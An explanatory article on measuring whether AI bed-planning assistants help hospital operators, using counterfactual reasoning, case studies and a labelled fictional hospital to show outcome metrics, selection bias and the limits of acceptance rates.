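# Measuring whether an AI planning assistant helps its human operator: outcome metrics and counterfactual evaluation

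## What does it mean for a planning assistant to help?

A planning assistant is software that proposes actions or plans to a person, the operator, who decides whether to carry them out. The operator might be a hospital bed manager finding a ward bed for each new patient, an emergency dispatcher, or an air traffic controller. The software affects patients, callers or aircraft only through the operator's choices, and the operator was already doing the job before the software arrived. The assistant therefore helps only if the operation runs better with it than it would have under an unaided operator, meaning the same kind of operator doing the same work without it. These tools are hard to evaluate mainly because nobody can observe the same day both with and without the assistant.

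HTN (2021), a health technology news outlet, reported that Kettering General Hospital in England was developing one such assistant, a tool for allocating beds. Bed managers there have to know which beds are free, which have oxygen, which can isolate an infectious patient and when each patient will leave. *Using AI to improve patient bed allocation decisions in hospital* (Accelerated Capability Environment, 2023), a case study by the Home Office unit that brought in the developers, reports that senior managers called the bed managers "super humans". The hospital ran less smoothly when they were on leave. This matters for evaluation because an assistant might add little for an expert but much more for the person covering for them.

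The developers, from the AI company Faculty, had 14 weeks for the project. NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes how they used historical records, including five years of admissions, to build a model that predicted how many patients with particular characteristics would arrive. They considered three ways of choosing a bed. A "greedy" method gives each patient the best bed free at the time. Monte Carlo tree search also takes account of likely arrivals in the next couple of hours, which requires a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, would have taken longer than the project allowed. The prototype used the greedy method because it needed little computing and was easy to explain. For patients coming through the emergency department, the screen showed ranked beds with reasons, and the bed manager made the final choice.

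This was a proof of concept, built around a virtual model of selected wards. NHS England lists shorter stays and fewer moves between beds as potential benefits. The Accelerated Capability Environment credits the prototype, "when used", with reducing moves, but gives no count of moves with or without the tool. Hospital staff tested the prototype, and one of them explained what support they needed at busy moments. Their comments are useful to a designer, but they aren't evidence that any patient reached a bed sooner.

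### From a suggestion to an outcome

Evaluations of much larger systems have the same gap. Bowden and Coiera (2017), in *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, reviewed 22 studies of shared electronic records, which let emergency staff see notes from a patient's family doctor. Some of these systems covered millions of people, yet they found no study that measured clinical outcomes or patient safety. They proposed that evaluators follow an "information value chain", in which each step depends on the one before and none is guaranteed: a clinician interacts with the record, retrieves information, makes a decision and starts a process such as ordering a test, after which an outcome may change.

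A planning assistant helps through a chain of events in which the software shows a suggestion, the operator reads it, the operator makes a changed decision (one they would not have made without the suggestion), staff carry out that decision, and the outcome improves. Timing is part of the decision, so a manager who picks the same bed an hour earlier because of the software has made a changed decision.

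This example uses a fictional hospital, Millbrook General, and made-up numbers to show the arithmetic. The hospital has 300 beds and two twelve-hour shifts a day, with one bed manager on duty per shift. About 20 emergency patients need a ward bed on each shift, and a planning assistant can suggest a bed for each of them.

Over five shifts, the assistant shows 100 suggestions, and the managers read 80. In 60 of those, the suggested bed is the one the manager would have picked anyway, at the same moment. The manager switches to the suggested bed in ten of the other 20. Two of the ten moves fall through because the ward has not cleaned the bed, so staff carry out eight. Five of those patients reach a suitable bed sooner, two are no better off, and one waits longer. The managers followed 70 of the 100 suggestions, so the acceptance rate is 70 per cent, but only five patients benefited.

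If any step falls to zero, the five gains vanish, however good the other steps are. The losses often begin with reading. At English out-of-hours and walk-in centres that took part in a national scheme for shared summaries, staff opened a summary in 4 per cent of all encounters, and in 21 per cent of those where one was available, according to a study in Bowden and Coiera's review. The last step can also fail. *The clinical adoption meta-model*, a framework for tracing how health information systems take hold, describes cases where staff change their behaviour as intended but outcomes do not change. Its example is a Dutch university hospital, where electronic prescribing with safety alerts significantly reduced medication orders containing errors. According to the framework, outcomes may already be about as good as they can get, the benefit may need longer to appear, or the new behaviour may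 have no link to the outcome. At Millbrook, a better-matched bed would not send a patient home earlier if the patient was waiting for a scan.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) assume in their statistical analysis that assistance affects a patient's outcome only through the clinician's decision. They conclude that a trial that finds no benefit may have tested sound advice delivered in an unhelpful way, so an evaluator who measures only the outcome will not know what to fix.

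### Two outcomes for every shift, one of them missing

The phrase "than it would have run without the assistant" has a standard notation. For each shift at Millbrook, let Y(1) be the average number of hours patients wait for a bed if the manager has the assistant, and Y(0) the average wait on that same shift if the manager works unaided. Y(1) and Y(0) are called potential outcomes. The assistant's effect on one shift is Y(1) − Y(0), and its average effect is the mean of those differences over all the shifts. A negative effect means the assistant shortened waits.

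Since Millbrook is invented, both columns can be filled in for six shifts.

| Shift | Y(0): wait unaided | Y(1): wait with assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday day | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Monday night | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuesday day | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Tuesday night | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wednesday day | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Wednesday night | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | −1 |

A real hospital observes only one of the two waits in each row. If the manager used the assistant on Monday day, the hospital records 6 hours, and the 7 hours is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case under the option not taken. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, says "we can observe only half" of such a table. More data adds rows, but each new row is also missing one of its two waits.

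Comparing a hospital with its own past doesn't supply the missing potential outcome. The textbook's example is someone who has a headache, takes an aspirin, and then finds the headache gone. The person before and the person after are two separate cases, each with one potential outcome missing, and the headache might have gone away by itself. Similarly, if a hospital installs an assistant in March and sees shorter waits in April, April might have been quieter anyway.

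Comparing shifts that used the assistant with shifts that did not can go wrong too. Suppose Millbrook's managers open it only on day shifts, when the queue is long. The hospital then records an average wait of 6.3 hours with the assistant and 4 hours without, and the assistant seems to add 2.3 hours, although it lengthened the wait on none of the six shifts. The arithmetic behind the error is simple:

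apparent effect = true effect on the shifts that used it + difference in unaided waits

2.3 = −1.7 + 4

Without the assistant, day shifts would have averaged 8 hours and night shifts 4. This 4-hour gap is selection bias, a difference between the groups that would exist even if nobody had the assistant.

Selection can also make a tool look better than it is. The same textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their health score by about 0.5 on average. When a doctor who knows how the treatment will affect each patient treats only those it won't harm, the treated patients end up 2.17 points above the untreated. When a second doctor decides by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. An experienced bed manager with a good sense of when to consult the software resembles the first doctor, so the logs of that manager's shifts would make the software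 look more helpful than it is.

The coin works because chance alone decides which shifts get the assistant, so busy shifts are no more likely than quiet ones to get it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, states as a theorem that when assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, each group's average outcome recovers the average potential outcome under that group's treatment. For Millbrook, there are 20 ways to give the assistant to three of the six shifts, and the average of the 20 resulting differences is exactly −1. Any single draw can still be far off. One of the 20 picks all three day shifts and gives the false 2.3 again, which is why a real trial needs many more than six shifts. Managers also have to follow the assignment, because selection bias returns if they borrow the assistant on busy shifts when it should be off.

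The notation also assumes that the wait on one shift does not depend on whether another shift had the assistant, which is doubtful where the night manager takes over the day shift's queue. "With the assistant" must also refer to a single version of it, because a version that only displays forecasts could have quite different effects from one that ranks beds.

Even a perfect experiment needs a precise definition of the effect it is meant to measure. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) calls a description of the exact treatment effect a study aims to quantify an estimand. The estimator is the statistical method used to calculate that effect, and the estimate is the resulting number. An estimand specifies the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome for each participant, how those outcomes are summarised, and how events that disrupt treatment are handled.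 For Millbrook, the estimand could be the difference in mean hours waited for a bed, over all shifts in a year, between having the assistant available and not having it, whether or not the manager opens it. Someone else might choose a different outcome, such as bed-hours freed (the hours by which beds become available earlier than they would have without the assistant, summed over beds).

The words "whether or not the manager opens it" mean that shifts count even when the manager ignores the assistant. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial in emergency bowel surgery that does something similar. It compares fluid treatment guided by a heart monitor with usual care, and counts patients in the monitor group even if staff do not follow the monitoring procedure correctly. A hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant generally wants the effect measured this way, because some of its managers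 will neglect the software. A designer may care more about the shifts on which managers use it. In the table, the average effect is −1 hour over all six shifts, the figure relevant to the hospital, and −1.7 hours over the day shifts, the figure relevant to the designer.

### Accurate, used or useful

People who ask whether a planning assistant works may want to know whether its suggestions are accurate, whether operators use them, or whether the operation does better with the assistant. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

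Accuracy is the easiest to check before anyone relies on the tool. In silent mode, the assistant runs on live cases and the hospital records its suggestions without showing them to the operator. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Silent running can catch serious faults. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants had an accuracy score of 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The patients' ages and the image format had changed. After corrections, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. Hospitals run these trials in widely different ways and have no formal guidelines for them, according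 to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

In silent mode, a hospital can check a bed-planning tool's forecast of a night's admissions the next morning, but it cannot check a suggested bed that the manager never used, because the outcome of that choice is counterfactual. Silent mode does show how often the tool and the unaided manager disagree, which gives a rough ceiling on how many decisions the suggestions could change if managers followed them. It cannot show whether patients would benefit. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion: once a tool's output drives action, an evaluation has to compare outcomes with and without it.

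Such comparisons are scarce. HealthDay (2026) reported that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues analysed 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found clinical effectiveness evaluations for three. Bed-allocation software is a different kind of product, so the figure is better evidence of how medical AI is evaluated than of how planning assistants are.

In trials, an accurate model has not always improved its operator's performance. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomised trial covering 5,242 emergency calls. A model monitored the calls and could alert the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. The model identified significantly more arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers without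 them.

People can also use an assistant's advice more without making better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail in a random subset of cases. When the judge could not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30 per cent of cases. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the judge's error rate. Following every recommendation would have led to more errors than the judge made in anticipating both missed court dates and new violent crime.

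## Which outcomes should be measured, and what is a freed bed-hour worth?

A hospital installs a bed-planning assistant so that patients reach suitable beds sooner. An outcome measure tracks a purpose of that kind, unlike a count of log-ins or accepted suggestions. Bed-hours freed is an attractive candidate because it adds many small improvements into one number. For each bed i that a patient leaves, let Rᵢ(0) be the time the patient would have left without the assistant, and Rᵢ(1) the time the patient left with it. Then

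bed-hours freed = sum over all beds of [Rᵢ(0) − Rᵢ(1)]

A patient who leaves later because of the assistant contributes a negative number. The hospital's records contain Rᵢ(1), but Rᵢ(0) is counterfactual, so every figure for bed-hours freed is partly an estimate. Last year's average discharge time can't simply replace Rᵢ(0), because other things have changed since then.

### Hours freed, usable and used

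Suppose that at Millbrook, the fictional 300-bed hospital, the assistant brings forward 20 discharges a day by 1.5 hours each, which frees 30 bed-hours. Four of the beds lack a cleaner or a nurse until the time they would have come free anyway, so only 16 beds, or 24 bed-hours, are usable. Only 12 of those beds have a patient waiting, so patients use 18 bed-hours.

On a busy day, many freed bed-hours can be lost before the beds are usable. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (*Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*, 2026) point out that before staff can give a bed to a patient from elsewhere, they have to check that the ward can accept the patient, that the team on duty can cope, and that the transfer can finish in time. Everyone may be able to see the bed on the hospital's screens long before these checks are finished.

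Managers often want the answer in beds rather than hours. The conversion uses Little's law, a theorem about queues:

L = λW

L is the average number of people in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each person stays. In hospital terms, the number of inpatients equals admissions multiplied by length of stay, according to ACP Hospitalist (2016), a magazine for hospital doctors. If Millbrook admits 40 patients a day and they stay seven days on average, it has 280 inpatients on an average day.

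*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. If A is the area under a graph of the number of people in the system over a period T, then A/T is the average number in the system, L. A is also the total time that everyone spent in the system, so dividing it by the number of people, N, gives the average time each person spent there, W. The arrival rate λ is N/T, so L = A/T = (N/T) × (A/N) = λW. Arrivals don't have to be steady, the order of service doesn't matter, and the law holds for any group of patients taken separately.

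For the 20 patients who leave early, λ is 20 a day and W falls by 1.5 hours, or 0.0625 days. The average number of occupied beds therefore falls by 20 × 0.0625 = 1.25, the same as 30 bed-hours divided by 24.

This assumes that the beds stay empty until their old release times. In the example, patients from the emergency department fill 12 of the beds straight away. Average ward occupancy then falls by only half a bed, because only 12 bed-hours go unused. The other 18 bed-hours reduce waiting time, so on average 0.75 fewer patients are waiting in the emergency department.

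Freeing a bed earlier in the day does not by itself let the hospital admit more patients, because most patients go home in the daytime, whatever hour they arrived. If the next patient takes the bed at 1.30 pm instead of 3 pm, and leaves a week later at 1.30 pm instead of 3 pm, the bed still serves one patient a week. The patient spends an hour and a half less in the emergency department, which is worth having, but the hospital gains no admission. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 1.25 beds by 365 days, divide by a seven-day stay, and claim room for 65 more patients a year.

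### The hour of day and the next bottleneck

A freed bed-hour is worth more when patients are waiting for a bed. Shi, Chou and colleagues, in *Models and Insights for Hospital Inpatient Operations*, studied National University Hospital in Singapore, which has about 1,000 beds. From January 2008 to June 2009, emergency patients waited an average of 2.82 hours for a general ward. Those whose doctors requested a bed between 7 and 10 am waited more than four hours on average, and over 30 per cent waited six hours or longer. Discharges peaked between 2 and 3 pm, so a patient who couldn't get a bed in the morning would probably wait until the afternoon.

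In July 2009 the hospital began a campaign for earlier discharge. By 2010 the share of patients leaving before noon had risen from 13 to 26 per cent. The average wait fell by three minutes, to 2.77 hours, and the share of patients waiting at least six hours fell from 6.52 to 5.13 per cent. Bed occupancy had also fallen, so Shi and colleagues could not attribute even these gains to the campaign.

Patients waited both for beds to become free and because of delays before and after staff allocated a bed, for instance when a ward was short of nurses. Shi and colleagues built a simulation that included these delays. In the simulation, moving the first peak of discharges to between 8 and 9 am and holding these delays steady through the day roughly evened out waits between morning and evening, but did little to reduce the daily average. Adding beds or shortening the allocation delays lowered the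 average.

An assistant that speeds up discharges in a hospital short of nurses could free many bed-hours without shortening waits. To check whether this happened, an evaluator also needs to know, for each bed, when the patient left, when the bed was clean and staffed, and how many suitable patients were waiting at that point. With those facts, bed-hours freed helps explain how the assistant worked, but it is a poor measure of whether patients benefited.

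### Alternatives to bed-hours

Each of the main alternatives is closer to something patients would notice, and each has a way of moving when nothing has improved.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients' waiting hours | Time spent waiting for a ward bed | Falls if staff use unsuitable wards |
| Delay days | Days in hospital after staff declare a patient fit to leave | Changes if staff declare patients fit earlier or later |
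| Length of stay | The whole admission | Varies so widely that small effects disappear |
| Cancelled operations | Harm to surgical patients when no bed is free | Falls if the hospital books fewer operations |

Length of stay is the usual choice. *Understanding the impacts of health information systems on patient flow management* (Nguyen, Wybrow and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 44 studies of hospital software, of which 25 measured length of stay and 14 measured waiting time. But length of stay is badly suited to an assistant that saves only an occasional hour, because stays vary so widely. *Morning Discharges and Patient Length of Stay in Inpatient General Internal Medicine* (Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean stay of 8.6 days at seven Ontario hospitals, with a standard deviation of 18.7 days. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²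 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference. For a difference of 1.5 hours in length of stay, that is about 1.4 million patients per group.

Time in the emergency department at the same hospitals had a standard deviation of 12.2 hours, so detecting a 1.5-hour difference would take about 1,100 patients per group. Both sample sizes assume that patients are independent of one another, which they aren't in a full hospital. A real trial would need more patients, but the contrast between the two would remain.

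A measure of waiting hours must define when the wait starts and ends. The Singapore measure ran from the decision to admit until the patient reached the ward, so it would include delays caused by a shortage of porters, which a measure ending when the bed was clean would miss. Waiting hours also differ in how much they matter. *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* (Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 studies of boarding, the practice of keeping admitted patients in the emergency department until a bed is free. In-hospital mortality was 10.2 per cent among patients who did not board, 4.4 per cent in the one-hour group and 21.8 per cent in the twelve-hour group. Leaving out a single study cut the twelve-hour figure to 3.9 per cent. Each group drew on different studies, and Altamura and colleagues concluded that the figures establish neither a danger threshold nor a steady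 rise in risk with each hour. An average wait gives an hour cut from a two-hour wait the same weight as an hour cut from a twelve-hour wait, and nobody yet knows the right weights.

Boarding also affects patients who aren't admitted, so a measure confined to admitted patients misses some of its effects. *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* (Berlyand, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 373,388 emergency visits, found that more patients left without being seen when boarding took up more of the department's beds.

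Delay days come closest to pure waste, since the patient no longer needs the hospital, and they are central to the disputed assessments of OPTICA, an NHS discharge tool. However, the count depends on when doctors declare a patient fit to leave. If a tool prompts doctors to do this a day sooner and patients go home when they would have anyway, delay days rise although nobody has stayed longer. Cancelled operations are harder to dispute, but they are few, and many are cancelled for reasons unrelated to beds.

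### Just-in-time beds at Massachusetts General Hospital

In *Evaluation and Implementation of a Just-In-Time Bed-Assignment Strategy*, Braaksma, Copenhaver and colleagues measured both waiting patients and idle beds. They tested a new rule for bed managers in Boston rather than an AI assistant, but such an assistant would help make the same decision.

In 2015, nurses at Massachusetts General assigned beds to planned surgical patients each morning, regardless of when their operations were scheduled. Clean beds then stood empty for people still in surgery, while others who were ready to move waited for beds that were still occupied. Across 314 surgical beds, this came to 11,181 idle hours in the year, an average of only 1.3 empty beds at any moment, but it affected 53 per cent of the post-operative patients who needed a general bed.

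Under the just-in-time rule, bed managers would assign a bed only when it was empty and the patient was ready to move. The hospital introduced the rule on four floors with 129 beds. At the same time, it let managers treat clinically similar floors as one pool, and it kept short-stay surgical patients in the recovery unit overnight by default instead of giving them a ward bed. The researchers had simulated these changes beforehand, using the 10,771 bed requests those floors received in 2015. The table shows the simulated effect of all three changes combined, alongside what the hospital later measured.

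| | Simulated before | Simulated after | Measured before | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, all patients (hours) | 4.76 | 3.94 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Average wait from emergency department (hours) | 3.57 | 3.33 | 3.66 | 2.45 |
| Average wait from recovery unit (hours) | 2.59 | 1.58 | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| Idle bed-hours per day | 54.6 | 7.8 | 38.8 | 19.0 |

Average waits fell by 25 per cent (99 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 40.9 per cent) between the period from July 2016 to January 2017 and the 11 weeks from 27 February 2017. Weekday admissions hardly changed, so a drop in demand is an unlikely explanation. But there was no control group, the two periods cover different seasons, and the changes took effect within a month of each other. In the simulation, the just-in-time rule alone cut the average wait by 13.3 per cent, while halving the number of short-stay patients alone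 did not change it. The simulation is the only evidence that the rule, rather than the rest of the package, reduced waits, and it greatly underestimated the fall in emergency patients' waits.

Idle time fell by half, less than the predicted 86 per cent. Records of when patients were medically ready were unreliable, so managers began looking for a bed as soon as a patient arrived in the recovery unit, before the patient could move. The project would have seemed disappointing if measured by idle bed-hours, but better than expected if measured by waiting hours. Waiting hours are the better choice because patients gain from a shorter wait, and Braaksma and colleagues also made them the study's primary metric.

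One group did worse, which the average does not show. Short-stay patients who still went from the recovery unit to a ward waited 5.29 hours, up from 2.83. Part of the increase probably came from deliberately keeping some of them overnight for observation, which the records did not distinguish from waiting.

### Discharge before noon

Many hospitals track the percentage of patients who leave before midday, reasoning that beds empty in the afternoon while emergency patients need them in the morning. *Do early discharges boost throughput?*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that doctors' bonus plans now commonly include this percentage. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026), a proposal for AI-supported hospital command centres, recommends it as one of three key indicators, along with time to a bed and boarding hours.

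Staff can raise the percentage of discharges before noon without helping anyone. Suppose a Millbrook patient is ready to leave at 4 pm on Monday, but the ward keeps the patient until 10 am on Tuesday. The hospital records a discharge before noon and loses 18 bed-hours, enough to cancel the gain from 12 patients who each left 1.5 hours early. *Afternoon Discharge Rounds for Capturing Missed Same-Day Opportunities* reviews the opposite practice, a second round in the afternoon to find patients who can still go home that day. A round that gets a patient out at 5 pm on Monday instead of 10 am on Tuesday frees 17 bed-hours but lowers the percentage.

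It is hard to establish whether hospitals hold patients overnight. *The Association Between Discharge Before Noon and Length of Stay* (Rajkomar, Valencia and colleagues, 2015) analysed 38,365 admissions at a San Francisco hospital that was pushing for earlier discharges. After adjusting for differences between patients, it found that stays ending before noon were 4.3 per cent longer than those ending later, and about 12 hours longer for emergency admissions. Staff may have kept those patients until morning, but a longer stay may also have given staff more time to arrange a morning departure, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

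Kirubarajan and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing days instead of patients. Across 189,781 admissions in Ontario, they found no significant association between the number of morning discharges on the day a patient was admitted and the patient's length of stay or time in the emergency department. A follow-up, *Morning Discharges Are Also Not Associated With Emergency Department Boarding Times*, found that each extra morning discharge was associated with 2.4 minutes less boarding, compared with an average boarding time of 9.6 hours.

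In ACP Hospitalist's *Putting discharge first* (2023), Marisha Burden and Angela Keniston discuss a randomised trial they led. At three US hospitals, 30 doctors saw departing patients first and 31 worked as usual. Patients left at 3.22 pm on average in the first group and 3.21 pm in the second. Length of stay did not differ, and doctors in the first group complained of disrupted work and worried about harm to patients. Klein's summary of the trial notes one limitation, that some doctors in the comparison group already saw departing patients first. The trial is good evidence that telling doctors to change their rounds achieves little. But departure times barely changed, so it can't show what would happen if patients did leave earlier.

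*The Effectiveness of a Multidisciplinary Electronic Discharge Readiness Tool* compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced such a tool and found no significant change in when doctors entered discharge orders.

Some hospitals report better results. *Discharge Before Noon* (Wertheimer, Jacobs and colleagues) described a New York programme in which the ratio of actual to expected length of stay fell by 9 per cent. Critics replied that the hospital had also made other changes, including extending medical and social services to weekends. *Increasing and sustaining discharges by noon* (Bailey, Segon and colleagues, 2024) followed a 650-bed Texas hospital for 41 months. Discharges before noon rose from 9.5 to 26.8 per cent, the length-of-stay ratio fell from 1.16 to 1.09, and risk-adjusted readmissions fell by 19.5 per cent.

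The Texas result counts against the idea that a before-noon target must lengthen stays. But the hospital had no control group, and its programme did much more than set a target. Doctors, nurses and case managers met every afternoon to identify what was keeping each patient in hospital, and assigned a named person to remove the obstacle. These meetings could shorten stays whatever the hour of discharge. The Hospitalist reported that at another hospital, discharges before noon rose from 5.0 to 11.4 per cent while median boarding time rose by 41 minutes. The percentage of discharges before noon can double while waits stay flat or lengthen, so a rise in it is not evidence that an assistant helps.

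### Balancing measures

A balancing measure tracks something that might get worse while the main outcome improves. For a tool that speeds up discharge, the obvious one is readmission within 30 days, because a patient who leaves too early may come back. About 12.5 per cent of the Ontario patients returned within 30 days. By the same rule of thumb, a trial would need about 18,000 patients in each group to detect a rise of one percentage point. A small study that finds "no significant increase" in readmissions could therefore have missed a meaningful one.

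For a tool that allocates beds, placement on the wrong ward is just as important. The quickest way to shorten a queue is to use any free bed, so a heart patient may end up on an orthopaedic ward whose staff mostly treat fractures. Wang and colleagues cite research by Song and others that links such placements with a longer remaining stay and a higher risk of readmission. An assistant could therefore cut waiting hours today but keep beds occupied for longer next week. Evaluators should count the patients placed outside their proper specialty and the later moves needed to correct those placements.

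The operator's workload should be measured too. In Boston, the just-in-time rule gave bed managers many more assignments to plan and monitor through the day, when pressure was highest. Studies rarely measure workload. Of the 44 that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, one measured staff stress.

The best-known workload scale is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Each rating runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a heavier load or a poorer performance. The simplest scoring method averages the six. Suppose a Millbrook manager's ratings, in that order, are 80, 10, 90, 70, 50 and 40 without the assistant, an average of 57, and 60, 10, 70, 60, 70 and 40 with it, an average of 52. The average has improved, but frustration has risen by 20 points.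 The six ratings are worth reporting separately because a frustrated manager may stop using the software.

### What the hours are worth in money

Varghese repeats a report that Tampa General Hospital in Florida eliminated 20,000 excess days of patient stay, which freed 30 beds and helped save $40 million a year. By Little's law, eliminating 20,000 days in one year would free about 55 beds, so either the days built up over nearly two years or the hospital counted days and beds differently. Varghese cautions against treating such figures as causal effects. It is also unclear whether the $40 million was money anyone could spend.

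A saving is cash-releasing if it reduces what the hospital spends, such as by letting it close a ward or book fewer agency nurses. It is non-cash-releasing if it frees beds or staff time that the hospital still pays for. Suppose Millbrook's accountants value a bed-day at £400. The 30 bed-hours freed each day are then valued at £500, or £182,500 a year. But Millbrook's spending hardly changes, because the freed time is only 90 minutes on each of 20 beds and the same nurses are on shift.

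The two kinds of saving can differ greatly. Manoukian and colleagues (2021), in *Bed days and costs associated with the inpatient burden*, estimated the cost of infections that patients catch in hospital. Cash costs made up 2.4 per cent of the total, and bed-days accounted for most of the inpatient costs.

Non-cash savings are still real if someone else benefits from the bed. Economists value that benefit as an opportunity cost, which is what the hospital gives up by not using the bed in another way. *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed-days* (Sandmann, Robotham and colleagues, 2017) found that methods differ on whether to count the second-best use, any available use, or the use the hospital actually chose. The value also depends on who is waiting, and an extra bed-day is worth little if nobody is. *The Value of Vaccines in Maintaining Health System* (Brassel and colleagues, 2022) separates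 planned patients who have waited less than 18 weeks from those who have waited longer, because a very long wait can make treatment more expensive or let health decline irreversibly.

The average cost of a bed-day is not a safe substitute either. *Revealing the value of a bed day* reports preliminary findings from four teaching hospitals in South Australia, which suggest that the cost of one more bed-day differs substantially from the average. For Millbrook, counting only the 18 hours that patients used reduces the £500 a day to £300, and the price of £400 per bed-day behind both figures remains doubtful. The hospital would do better to report the hours used and the kind of patient who used them, then any fall in actual spending. If it also puts a monetary value on the remaining benefit, it should state the assumption behind that value.

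### Fixing one primary outcome in advance

With so many measures, some will improve by luck. If an assistant has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 40 per cent. The remedy is to name one primary outcome before anyone sees the data and treat the others as secondary. Veeva's *Discharge in the AM*, a listing of the randomised trial of doctors' rounds, gives the time of the discharge order as the primary outcome and length of stay as a secondary one. Order times showed the researchers whether doctors had acted sooner, but earlier orders would not have shown whether any patient was better off.

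An evaluator needs to specify how an outcome will be summarised, as well as which outcome will be measured, because the choice of summary can change the result. In Boston the average wait fell by 25 per cent and the median wait by 74.5 per cent. In Singapore the average wait fell by 2 per cent and the share of patients waiting at least six hours fell by 21 per cent. An evaluator who chose the summary after seeing the results could make either hospital's change look modest or impressive.

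The times must also come from records that the assistant doesn't alter. If the software's reminders lead staff to record "ready to move" sooner, measured waits will lengthen even though patients move no later than before. In Boston, fewer than half of the recovery-unit patients had a recorded readiness time within two hours of arriving, so the researchers treated the rest as ready at two hours. An evaluator should choose a rule like that beforehand and apply it both with and without the assistant.

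Millbrook's primary outcome could be the mean hours from the decision to admit an emergency patient to the patient's arrival in a ward bed. It would cover every emergency patient who needs a ward bed during the trial, whether or not the manager opens the assistant, because giving one patient a bed sooner may keep another waiting. If a patient dies, leaves or transfers elsewhere while waiting, the wait up to that moment would count, and the hospital would report the number of such patients separately. The protocol would also state the smallest improvement worth paying for, say 30 minutes, and the largest acceptable rise in readmissions and wrong-ward placements. Millbrook would register the dated protocol before the first shift on which a manager uses the assistant.

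## What do usage and acceptance rates show?

A planning assistant's logs record from the first day how often managers opened it, how many suggestions it displayed and how many of those they followed. Data on waiting hours take months to collect and then need a comparison. The first results a hospital sees are therefore likely to be counts of how the tool was used. Published figures for the NHS discharge tool OPTICA include such counts.

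Suppose that over six shifts at Millbrook, 120 emergency patients need a ward bed. The managers open the assistant on five of the shifts. It shows them suggestions for 100 patients, and they follow the suggestions for 80.

| Measure | Definition | Millbrook | What it can diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ins | Times the operator opens the tool | 5 of 6 shifts | Poor access, poor training, or no reason to open it |
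| Coverage | Share of relevant decisions for which the operator sees a suggestion | 100 of 120 (83%) | Missing data, or patients the tool can't handle |
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions shown that the operator follows | 80 of 100 (80%) | A sudden fault, or advice that doesn't fit the work |
| Override rate | Share of suggestions shown where the operator does something else | 20 of 100 (20%) | Facts the tool lacks, or advice that is hard to carry out |

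The managers followed 80 per cent of the assistant's suggestions, but they followed a suggestion for only 67 per cent of the patients. If the assistant made no suggestions for patients who need isolation, who are often the hardest to place, coverage would fall and the acceptance rate might rise. Both percentages also depend on what counts as following a suggestion. A manager might choose the suggested bed two hours later, or another bed on the suggested ward, and two hospitals could easily count those cases differently.

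Each of the four measures can reveal within a week that a step between suggestion and outcome has failed, but a high figure shows only that one step has worked.

### What one suggestion is worth

Let D(0) be the decision the manager would make without the suggestion, and D(1) the decision the manager makes after seeing it. Wang and Baiocchi's assumption, that assistance affects a patient only through the decision, has a useful consequence. If D(1) and D(0) are the same, the patient's outcome is the same either way, so the suggestion gained nothing. Only changed decisions contribute to the average:

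benefit per suggestion = chance of a changed decision × average gain when the decision changes

In symbols, if G is the gain from a suggestion in bed-hours, then

E[G] = P(D(1) ≠ D(0)) × E[G | D(1) ≠ D(0)]

where E is an average, P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "among cases where". The acceptance rate does not appear in the formula.

At Millbrook, 70 of the 80 accepted suggestions were for the bed that the manager would have picked anyway, at the same moment. The other ten changed the decision. Seven of them freed 3 bed-hours each, and three lost 2 bed-hours each, perhaps because the patient soon had to move again. The net gain is 21 − 6 = 15 bed-hours. The formula gives the same result. A suggestion has a 0.10 chance of changing the decision, and a changed decision gains 1.5 bed-hours on average, so the expected gain is 0.15 bed-hours per suggestion, or 15 bed-hours for all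 100 suggestions.

If the supplier credited every acceptance with 3 bed-hours, it would report 240 bed-hours, 16 times the actual 15. Of the 225 surplus bed-hours, 210 come from suggestions that changed nothing and 15 from counting the three harmful changes as successes.

The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the software displays. Suppose managers enter their own choice first, so that the software can check whether its suggestion matches, and suppose they respond to each suggestion as before.

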